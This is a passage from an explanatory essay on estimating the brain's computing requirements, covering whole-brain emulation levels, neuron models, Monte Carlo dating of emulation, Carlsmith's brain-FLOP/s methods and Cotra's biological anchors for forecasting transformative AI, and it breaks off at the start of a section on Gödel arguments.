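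In an informal poll, the workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic about more abstract models. Two others thought that some elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, even if a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala expected that capturing all the effects of ion channels and chemical messengers would probably take level 6 or lower. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants, including philosophers and an economist. The computing power required for levels 4 to 6 varies by a factor of ten million, from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Even the lowest figure is above Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for matching the brain on tasks.

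### What a single neuron computes

A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, branching fibres that carry them towards the cell body. The simplest spiking models, called integrate-and-fire, ignore the branches. They add up incoming signals as if they all arrived at one point and produce a spike when the total crosses a threshold. In real dendrites, signals that arrive close together on a branch can have a combined effect much larger or smaller than their sum. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as one of the most important recent findings of computational neuroscience, because it lets parts of a single neuron act as small neural networks.

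In 2004, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich compared how much computation common neuron models need. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time and reproduces three of the firing patterns and related features he looked for. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations, which model the opening and closing of ion channels, take about 1,200 FLOP and reproduce nineteen. Izhikevich's own model takes 13 FLOP and reproduces twenty-one. It leaves out the ion channels and keeps only the mathematical form of their combined behaviour.

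For 1e11 neurons, Izhikevich's model would need about 1e15 FLOP/s and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations about 1e17, not counting synapses or dendrites. This suggests that a simulation can leave out much of the biophysics without losing much. The difference in computation may be smaller in practice, because Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per neuron per millisecond when a simulation requires higher accuracy or shorter time steps.

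To include dendrites, modellers divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, and let current flow between neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse. If each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, simulating a single cell requires about 1e10 FLOP/s and simulating the brain about 1e21. Far fewer compartments may be enough. A 2006 review by Andreas Herz and colleagues, which Sandberg and Bostrom cite, found that models with a few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, with some nonlinear dendritic effects as a possible exception. Zanichelli and colleagues say that many situations require two to five compartments.

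In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial network to predict when a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, given the same incoming spikes. The network needed five to eight layers to match the simulation accurately. When they removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the simulated neuron, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from the nonlinear effects of NMDA receptors on the dendrites.

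Running the deep network takes about 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron. For a brain of 1e11 neurons, that comes to 1e21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure of 1e15. There are several reasons to think this overstates the compute needed.

The experiment found a network that was large enough, but it didn't establish how much smaller another kind of program could be. At 1e10 FLOP/s, the network needs about as much computation as a direct simulation with 10,000 compartments, so it is hardly a compressed description of what the neuron does. The network also had to reproduce the timing of one cell's spikes to the millisecond, and nobody has shown that a person's performance depends on each neuron at that precision. Multiplying the network's computation by the number of neurons in the brain also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 16 billion neurons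 for the cerebral cortex and 69 billion for the cerebellum, where most cells are small and have few inputs. Counting only the cortical neurons would lower the total to 1.6e20 FLOP/s.

The network could also understate the computation needed to reproduce a living cell, because it imitated a simulation of one. Anything the simulation left out, such as long-term changes in the synapses, is missing from the network too.

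### Spikes and time steps

Simulations update neurons far more often than the neurons fire. Human cortical neurons at rest often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second, while the models at levels 4 and 5 recalculate their entire state 1,000 to 10,000 times per second.

The steps are this short because the exact timing of spikes may carry information. Some neurons signal by how often they fire, which a model with longer steps could capture. But people recognise images too quickly for their neurons to average over many spikes. Some synapses also strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom found the evidence that exact timing matters incomplete, so they cautiously recommend a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, and about 0.1 milliseconds to match the speed at which ion channels open. A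 model that tracked individual channels and enzymes would need steps ten to a thousand times shorter.

An event-driven simulation can time spikes precisely without constant recalculation, because it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives and can record the arrival time to any precision. An ordinary simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds updates each synapse 10,000 times a second to process perhaps one spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses would cut the computation for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, even if the neurons themselves still ran in fixed steps. They add that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to convert because their voltages change continuously, and that tracking events can cancel out the savings in dense networks with many spikes. Their estimate still shows that a given level of detail does not require a fixed amount of computation,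 since a different algorithm for the same model can change the amount by more than the difference between one level and the next.

### Glia and chemical signals

The brain also contains glial cells, which insulate and supply neurons. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, and glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "possible" that an emulation would have to include glia. Including them would increase the storage required at least tenfold. Computation would increase much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds and the program could update it far less often than spikes.

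Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often over a wider area and for longer than a signal at a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200, and cite an estimate, based on receptors with no known matching chemical, that about 50 more transmitters remained undiscovered. They think an emulation would very likely need the unknown ones too, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. They expect only minor problems in adding the unknown ones to a simulation, since these probably work much like known ones, but they consider measuring how all neuromodulators interact a sizeable challenge. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mutants of the roundworm *C. elegans* that lack particular signalling peptides have many behavioural defects, and that most brain models still leave neuromodulation out.

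Learning adds more chemistry, because about 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing the strength of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that much of this chemistry is redundant and that a handful of variables per synapse would reproduce most of what experimenters observe, though they leave open whether the full chain of reactions matters. An emulation without synaptic change could not form lasting new memories, which would make it unsuitable for most jobs.

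Slow processes like these need not add much computation to a simulation. The level 6 estimate of 1e25 FLOP/s assumes that the program updates every metabolite 10,000 times per second. If ten times per second were enough, the same calculation would give 1e22, the estimate for level 5. Some reactions in neurons take less than a millisecond, so the full saving is unlikely, but the example shows that including many neglected biological processes does not necessarily raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude. It is harder to find out how each process works, which is a matter of component tractability and requires measurements that more computing power cannot replace.

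### How researchers derived dates for emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a project could afford the computing power for each level. They used two trends in processing power per dollar, which rises tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. With $1 million, a project could afford to run a spiking network (level 4) in 2019 on the faster trend and 2042 on the slower one. The dates are 2033 and 2068 for level 5, and 2044 and 2087 for level 6. With $1 billion, a project could start 11 years sooner on the faster trend or 19 years sooner on the slower one. Their rough conclusion was that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

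The hardware part of this forecast has held up fairly well. The faster series starts from Roadrunner, the leading supercomputer of 2008, which cost about $100 million, so its dates are better read as dates for the largest machines than for million-dollar ones. On that reading, it predicted a machine of 1e18 FLOP/s in 2019. The slower series predicted that a billion-dollar project could afford such a machine in 2023. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, exceeded 1.5e18 FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for supercomputers of this class. No emulation followed, because other things it required were also missing.

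Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, took the other requirements into account. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random many times over and counts how often each result comes up. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios went through these steps:

1. Draw the level of detail required, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of about one level, and look up its cost in FLOP/s.
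2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future course for computing power per dollar, by fitting a curve that eventually levels off to a random resampling of historical data. The date on which the budget covers the cost is the hardware date.
4. Draw a year within the next thirty in which large-scale research on scanning begins. Add about ten years, give or take ten, to get the scanning date.
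5. Draw a date, with a much wider spread, for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model.
6. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation.

Among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computing power levelled off too early and emulation never arrived.

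When Sandberg switched to an older set of data on computing prices, the median date of emulation moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. The median is stable partly because it excludes those scenarios. Quoting 2064 as the expected date of emulation therefore omits a probability of failure that depends heavily on how one extrapolates computing prices.

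Sandberg treats computability in the same way. If brains are not computable, no emulation will arrive, but he regards the probability of this as impossible to estimate and notes that it does not affect the date if emulation is feasible. This is logically correct, because doubt about computability lowers the chance that emulation ever arrives without changing the distribution of dates if it does. Doubt about the level of detail does affect the date, since moving from level 5 to level 6 multiplies the computation required by a thousand and delays the hardware by 11 to 19 years on the 2008 trends. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the model is more useful for comparing such effects than for its median.

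### Hardware and data in 2025

Seventeen years after the 2008 roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They report that the roadmap's estimates run from 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s for levels of detail 3 to 9. Including single molecules would extend the range to 1e43 FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources that two fairly simple models would need. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other gives each neuron five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and has synapses that weaken with use and then recover. On these assumptions, a single modern graphics processor could run a worm's or a fruit fly's brain, and a small cluster could run a mouse's. A human brain would need a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus, which was built from 100,000 processors.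 Colossus could in theory perform more than 1e20 FLOP/s at low precision. They do not present the more detailed model as an upper limit, because neither model includes glia, neuromodulators or the long-term changes in synapses that new memories require.

Researchers have already simulated networks with roughly as many neurons as the human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, at best 65 times slower than real time. Both simulations tested whether the hardware could run networks of this size. Lu's team had no wiring diagram, so they inferred the connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, and used far fewer synapses than the roughly 164 trillion in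 the human neocortex alone. Their network reproduced some patterns in brain-scan data but did not think or talk, and its size alone gave no reason to expect that it would.

Memory and the links between chips limit such simulations more than arithmetic does, because a processor has to fetch the state of each synapse before updating it, and spikes have to travel between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of simulating a mouse brain, which needs about 1e14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One recent graphics processor can supply the arithmetic but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. The model would have to be spread over at least four to seven of these processors, and the links between them would then limit its speed.

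Memory and communication between chips have been falling further behind arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4 over the same interval. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for arithmetic, ten for memory and fourteen for the links. A forecast based on the price of a FLOP will therefore give too early a date if memory or communication limits the simulation. Sandberg left memory out of the 2014 model because he believed there would be enough storage many years before there was enough processing power.

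Data are scarcer still. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells have been fully checked. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing of neurons. AI is now quickly reducing the cost of correction. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one recent system sped up correction 84-fold on high-quality images.

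A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. Researchers learn this by recording living neurons, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such recordings will never be possible in humans. They hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour and then apply the rules to larger brains. There has been some progress in the mouse cortex, where the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

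The worm *C. elegans* shows how much these gaps matter. It has 302 neurons, researchers published its wiring in 1986, and any modern graphics processor could run a detailed model of it. Existing models reproduce particular behaviours, such as basic movement, but fall well short of the whole animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that attempts at emulation would test the computability assumption, because a brain that did something uncomputable should differ noticeably from its model. The worm does not yet provide such a test, because so much information is missing that it would be just as hard to copy if it were computable. Researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and one analysis found that models trained purely on recordings would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist to predict its neural activity well.

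## Brain-compute estimates and biological anchors

Most forecasters who start from the brain want to estimate its FLOP/s, not copy it. They can do this without a scan or a working model, based on what neurons do, how much energy neurons use, or how much compute existing programs need for similar tasks. Carlsmith tried four methods of this kind after consulting more than 30 experts.

The estimates rest on an assumption he doesn't defend, that a powerful enough non-quantum computer can do the brain's tasks. He lists sceptics of this assumption, including the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose.

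Carlsmith makes a substantial assumption, that some program of realistic size can do what the brain does. The assumption would be quite safe if the program could be any size. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, and his examples all have time limits, such as an hour to solve a software problem or a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. A big enough lookup table, like the one in Aaronson's essay, could do any task of limited length. But Carlsmith excludes such tables by ruling out "unrealistically extreme abundance" of memory.

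All his probabilities depend on this assumption. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. That estimate excludes the chance that no amount of digital computation would be enough.

Carlsmith's figures may also be far above the minimum compute needed to match the brain. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. That many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

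### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. For signals crossing synapses, the calculation is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike.

The low estimate is 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s, and the high estimate is 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

Energy use limits the firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Many older estimates assumed far higher rates. If Kurzweil's multiplication used at most one spike per second instead of 200 calculations per second, it would give no more than 1e14.

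One FLOP per spike represents adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure of 100 covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates it takes to reproduce how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, plus some margin for other complications.

Carlsmith separately estimates the compute needed to determine when each neuron fires. The simple function that artificial neural networks use, recalculated every 10 milliseconds, requires 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations raise the total to 1e17 FLOP/s. Detailed models of dendrites can require far more compute, but he does not think there is strong evidence that they are necessary.

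The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Training an artificial network the usual way takes roughly twice as much compute as running it, because it adds a backward pass through the network to the forward one. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on its two sides might take three to five FLOP per update. More elaborate training methods can take vastly more, but Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which leaves his overall range unchanged after rounding. He adds nothing for glia, neuromodulators and other signals, because most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes.

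The mechanistic method relies on the argument that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the neuron sends. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore leave out everything else in the cell. This is a good reason to ignore most of the molecules, but it doesn't show that the rule linking incoming to outgoing signals is computable, or that computing it takes few operations. The method assumes both, and puts the compute needed at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike.

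Several experts suggested that the rule relating a neuron's inputs to its outputs must be fairly simple because so little information passes through the neuron. In Carlsmith's illustration, 10,000 to 100,000 bits arrive each second and about 10 leave. He thinks this may be a good argument, but points out that a small input can require a great deal of computation. The number RSA-240, the product of two primes, is only about 800 bits long, and finding its factors took about 900 years of processor time. A neuron could factor such numbers without unusual bandwidth, and simulating it would take an enormous amount of computation. Nobody suggests that neurons do this, but bandwidth alone does not rule it out, so the reason for ruling it out has to come from biology.

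The method also assumes event-driven synapses. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

The method could also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith applies it to a V100, a graphics processor with 2e10 transistors that switch about 1e9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 1e14. An analyst who didn't know how the chip worked would overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000. The method could similarly overestimate the compute needed to model neurons. Recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways, so a model might not need to represent each neuron.

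Neuroscientists disagree about whether estimates of the brain's compute are more likely to be too low or too high. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the cell's complexity and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing. Because there is so little data, their estimates depend largely on which starting point they choose. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low figures because of how he found those experts.

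### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, then scales up the computing power that program needs to cover the whole brain. The classic example is Moravec's retina estimate, which came to 1e14 when scaled up by size. Carlsmith shows that the result depends heavily on the measure used for scaling, since the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across all the measures he considers, the whole-brain estimate ranges from 1e12 to 1e15.

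Moravec's figure for the retina itself may be too low, because it covers only the detection of edges and movement. The retina also anticipates motion, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to the brightness of the surroundings and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. More recent models use artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal ganglion cells send to the brain through the optic nerve. Carlsmith calculates that two such models need about 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

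Part of this difference may arise because Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movements, whereas the networks had to reproduce the retina's neural code. Carlsmith gives the higher figures little weight because researchers have not looked hard for smaller networks. He also notes that some image classifiers recognise objects in larger pictures using a similar amount of computation.

Carlsmith bases his visual cortex estimate on classifiers of this kind. EfficientNet-B2 includes the correct label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person, and needs 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, to 1e12 FLOP/s, because people cope better with unfamiliar pictures. He assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity,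 or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, which gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His full range is 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

He describes these inputs as "very made-up", and the problem is partly conceptual. Asking what fraction of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may make no more sense than asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex are similar. In one study of monkeys, a model built on a trained classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in how neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to pictures. But the picture explained less than 15% of the activity in nearly half of the neurons recorded, which were apparently also responding to other things.

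The functional method doesn't depend on the physical Church–Turing thesis for the part of the brain it samples. A working program proves that a digital computer can do that part's job and shows how much computation the job takes. Both points remain uncertain for the rest of the brain.

The retina may be simpler than the cortex, since its circuits probably change less with experience and signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction. But the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other circuits, and Moravec argued that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. These arguments bear on the compute required per neuron or synapse, and would not persuade someone who thinks other brain regions use a different kind of physics.

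### Energy and erased bits

The limit method looks for an upper bound in physics. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, says that a device that erases a bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy into its surroundings, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, that is 3e-21 joules. The brain uses at most about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than about 7e21 bits per second.

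Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, the two original numbers can't be recovered. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform about 1e21 such operations per second. Current designs for 8-bit multiplication erase about 512 bits per operation, which would lower the limit to about 1e19.

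These figures limit what a *computer* could do on 20 watts. To turn them into a limit on brain FLOP/s, one has to assume that

FLOP/s needed to match the brain ÷ bits the brain erases per second ≤ 1.

Landauer's principle does not imply this. Carlsmith states the assumption explicitly and explains it by returning to the bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of brick, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is made mainly of steel, we can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks a new one would need.

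Some computations need many FLOPs but don't have to erase anything. A device that factors a product of two primes loses no information about its input, because multiplying the factors gives the product back. More generally, a machine can do any computation in *logically reversible* steps, which allow the input to be worked out from the output. It can make multiplication reversible, for example, by keeping one of the two original numbers. The extra time and memory this requires seem manageable, though some researchers dispute this. A brain that worked reversibly could therefore do much more than one FLOP of computation for each bit it erased.

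Most of the experts who discussed the limit with Carlsmith thought the ratio was below 1, probably by several orders of magnitude. The physicist Jess Riedel argued that perception has to discard information, because the brain must reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye to something as simple as whether to dodge a rock to the left or right. Jared Kaplan, another physicist, expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation, because they rarely do much with a bit before erasing it.

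Christiano was less convinced by this kind of argument. If evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible and play a part in its computation.

The experts' arguments from hardware are stronger. A reversible computer would save energy only if its parts wasted very little, and the brain's parts waste a lot. A cortical spike releases at least ten billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Even one molecule of ATP, which supplies energy to cells, releases about 36 times the minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2e19 FLOP/s. Kaplan added that reversible computing is unlikely in anything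 as large and warm as neurons, especially because many of their signals travel by diffusion.

This is good evidence that the brain's operations use a lot of energy. But the limit method also requires that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters in each operation, and wasted heat does not show that, because a process can waste energy and still be very hard to simulate. On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating every molecule in the brain needs 1e43 FLOP/s, or about 1e21 FLOP for each bit that the brain could erase. The limit method gives a much lower figure because it assumes that almost none of that molecular detail matters for the tasks, which is close to assuming scale separation.

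Quantum computation would be a more serious problem. The basic operations of a quantum computer are reversible, so they need not erase any bits, and a classical computer might need exponentially many steps to reproduce them. However much energy the surrounding cells used, a quantum process would be no easier to simulate. The limit method assumes that quantum theories of the brain are false, so it cannot be used as evidence against them.

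Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He says he believes this mainly because the experts seemed confident, and that their most persuasive arguments hardly rely on Landauer's principle. His estimate is better understood as expert judgement about neurons than as a limit set by physics.

### Comparing communication

The communication method estimates the brain's compute from how fast information moves around it. Christiano's rough estimate was 1e9 bytes per second over long distances and 1e11 between nearby neurons. A V100 GPU has 10 to 300 times the capacity on comparable measures. If evolution and chip designers are about equally good at balancing communication against computation, the brain should perform no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

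Comparing memory gives a different estimate. If each synapse stores about a byte, 3,000 to 30,000 V100s would hold as much as a brain, and together they would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts used another measure, how fast a machine can follow links in a large network. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they follow per second. Applying that ratio to the brain's spikes gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

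Carlsmith had not checked the estimates based on traffic between neurons and puts little weight on them. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the brain can be simulated. The amount of traffic indicates how much computation happens inside neurons only if the two are related as they are in chips. If neurons did something uncomputable or quantum between spikes, the traffic could be the same.

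### The training formula

Running a program is only part of the cost, since somebody has to create it first. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI). This means a model that, once many copies of it are running, changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The formula is

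Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

*F* is the computation that the finished model does per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process that many words.

*H* is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much data, measured in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In Cotra's example, a system that answers customer-service calls could have a horizon as long as a call if its performance could be judged only by the call's outcome. But its horizon is probably much shorter, because most of what it has to learn is how to produce a sensible next sentence. Skills whose results take years to appear would have horizons of years.

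*P* is the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The model needs K × P^α horizons' worth of data, where *K* and *α* are constants that describe how the amount of data grows with *P*.

Cotra bases *F* on the brain. She centres it on 1e16, ten times her central estimate of brain FLOP/s, which draws on Carlsmith's work. The factor of ten reflects a judgement about how sophisticated AI designs were in 2020. For *P*, she assumes that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, which gives a central figure of 3e14 parameters. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one horizon of data per parameter, the total is 1e16 × 30 × 3e14, or roughly 1e32 FLOP.

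### Six anchors

Cotra estimated the training compute by combining six hypotheses, or anchors, that use biology in different ways, and she gave each a weight. The table uses figures from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | How it sets the training computation | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 to 1e3 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, with H from 1e3 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
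| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, with H from 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with one parameter per byte of the human genome and a long horizon | 1e33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

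The three neural-network anchors depend on brain FLOP/s in two ways. A higher brain estimate raises *F*, and it also raises the number of parameters, *P*, because Cotra ties *P* to the amount of computation. Multiplying the brain estimate by *m* therefore multiplies the training compute by m^(1+α). If α were 1, a brain estimate ten times higher would make training take a hundred times as much compute.

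The genome anchor uses the same *F*, but its parameter count does not rise with the brain estimate. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so this anchor assumes fewer than 1e9 parameters, compared with 3e14 for the neural-network anchors. It also assumes that training, like evolution, would find a compact set of instructions from which a capable mind could develop. Cotra pairs this anchor only with long horizons because evolution gets feedback about once a generation.

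The lifetime anchor uses brain FLOP/s directly. Epoch AI puts the anchor at about 1e27 FLOP before the final adjustments, but doesn't explain why this is a thousand times the 1e24 FLOP that follows from 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra thought the anchor was too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than natural ones. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, would already have been transformative.

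The evolution anchor estimates the computation done by the nervous systems of ancestral animals. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 of these animals were alive at any time and that their nervous systems did, on average, as much computation as a nematode worm's. If this lasted for about a billion years, the total of 1e41 FLOP implies roughly 3,000 FLOP/s per animal, or about 10 FLOP/s for each of a worm's 302 neurons. A human neuron would do about 10,000 FLOP/s if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. Because the anchor doesn't use the human brain, an argument that something special happens only in human brains would not affect it. It would fail if neurons in general did something that takes far more computation to reproduce. For example, quantum computation in worms would make 10 FLOP/s per neuron far too low.

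### Stated and inherited assumptions

Anchors with a total weight of 80% depend on an estimate of human brain FLOP/s, and another 10% depends on an estimate for simpler animals. Cotra discusses many of the assumptions she adds to these estimates, including the factor of ten in *F*, the number of parameters, and the horizon length, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI lists others, such as basing the estimates on 2020 algorithms.

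The value of *F* depends on the assumption that non-quantum computers can do the brain's tasks, but the formula has no separate term for that assumption. Carlsmith states it at the start of his report, but when the figure of 1e15 appears as one input among several, a reader can easily mistake it for a measurement. The value also depends on the assumptions that a synapse needs no computation between spikes and that slow chemical signals add little to the computation required.

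The 10% that Cotra sets aside partly covers the chance that such assumptions fail. If simulating neurons took a billion times more computation than Carlsmith thought, and AI needed as much computation as the simulation, most of the anchors would be too low. But the 10% also covers every other reason why training might need more computation, such as less efficient learning. Cotra did not derive it from an assessment of quantum or uncomputable processes, so it is not an estimate of the chance that the physical Church–Turing thesis fails for brains.

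The anchors use the brain as a guide to how large a capable model has to be, so they also don't need it to be simulable in the way an emulation does. If the brain relied on an uncomputable process but a digital program of 1e16 FLOP/s could still do the same jobs, *F* would be right even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. Deriving *F* from the functional method would avoid this problem, because that method compares programs with tasks and doesn't depend on how neurons work.

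The table below shows which claims each method depends on. It includes whole-brain emulation and forecasts that extrapolate trends in AI capabilities without using a brain estimate. "Inherited" means a method depends on the claim only because its brain estimate does.

| Method | Computability claim | Efficient-simulation claim | Task claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | Needed | Needed, at the chosen level of detail | Follows from efficient simulation |
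| Mechanistic | Needed, for signals between cells | Needed, at about 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | Follows from efficient simulation |
| Functional | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, with the rest of the brain's tasks costing about as much as the sampled ones |
| Limit | Needed | Needed, at no more than one FLOP per erased bit | Follows from efficient simulation |
| Communication | Needed | Needed, with a chip's balance of computation and communication | Follows from efficient simulation |
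| Neural-network and genome anchors | Inherited through *F* | Inherited through *F* | Needed, and training must find the program |
| Lifetime anchor | Inherited through brain FLOP/s | Inherited through brain FLOP/s | Needed, and training must be nearly as efficient as human learning |
| Evolution anchor | Inherited, for ancestral animals | Inherited, for ancestral animals | Needed, and a search as large as evolution must find the program |
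| Trend-based forecasts | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

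## Gödel arguments that human thought is not computable

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that the computability claim about brains is false. They used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that people can recognise certain mathematical truths that no computer could. If they are right, something in the brain is uncomputable, even if no one has found it. Penrose later proposed that it lies in quantum effects inside neurons, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on that proposal.

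### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving other statements from them. The rules are exact enough for a computer to check any proof, so a computer can list everything the system proves by working through all possible proofs in order of length. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

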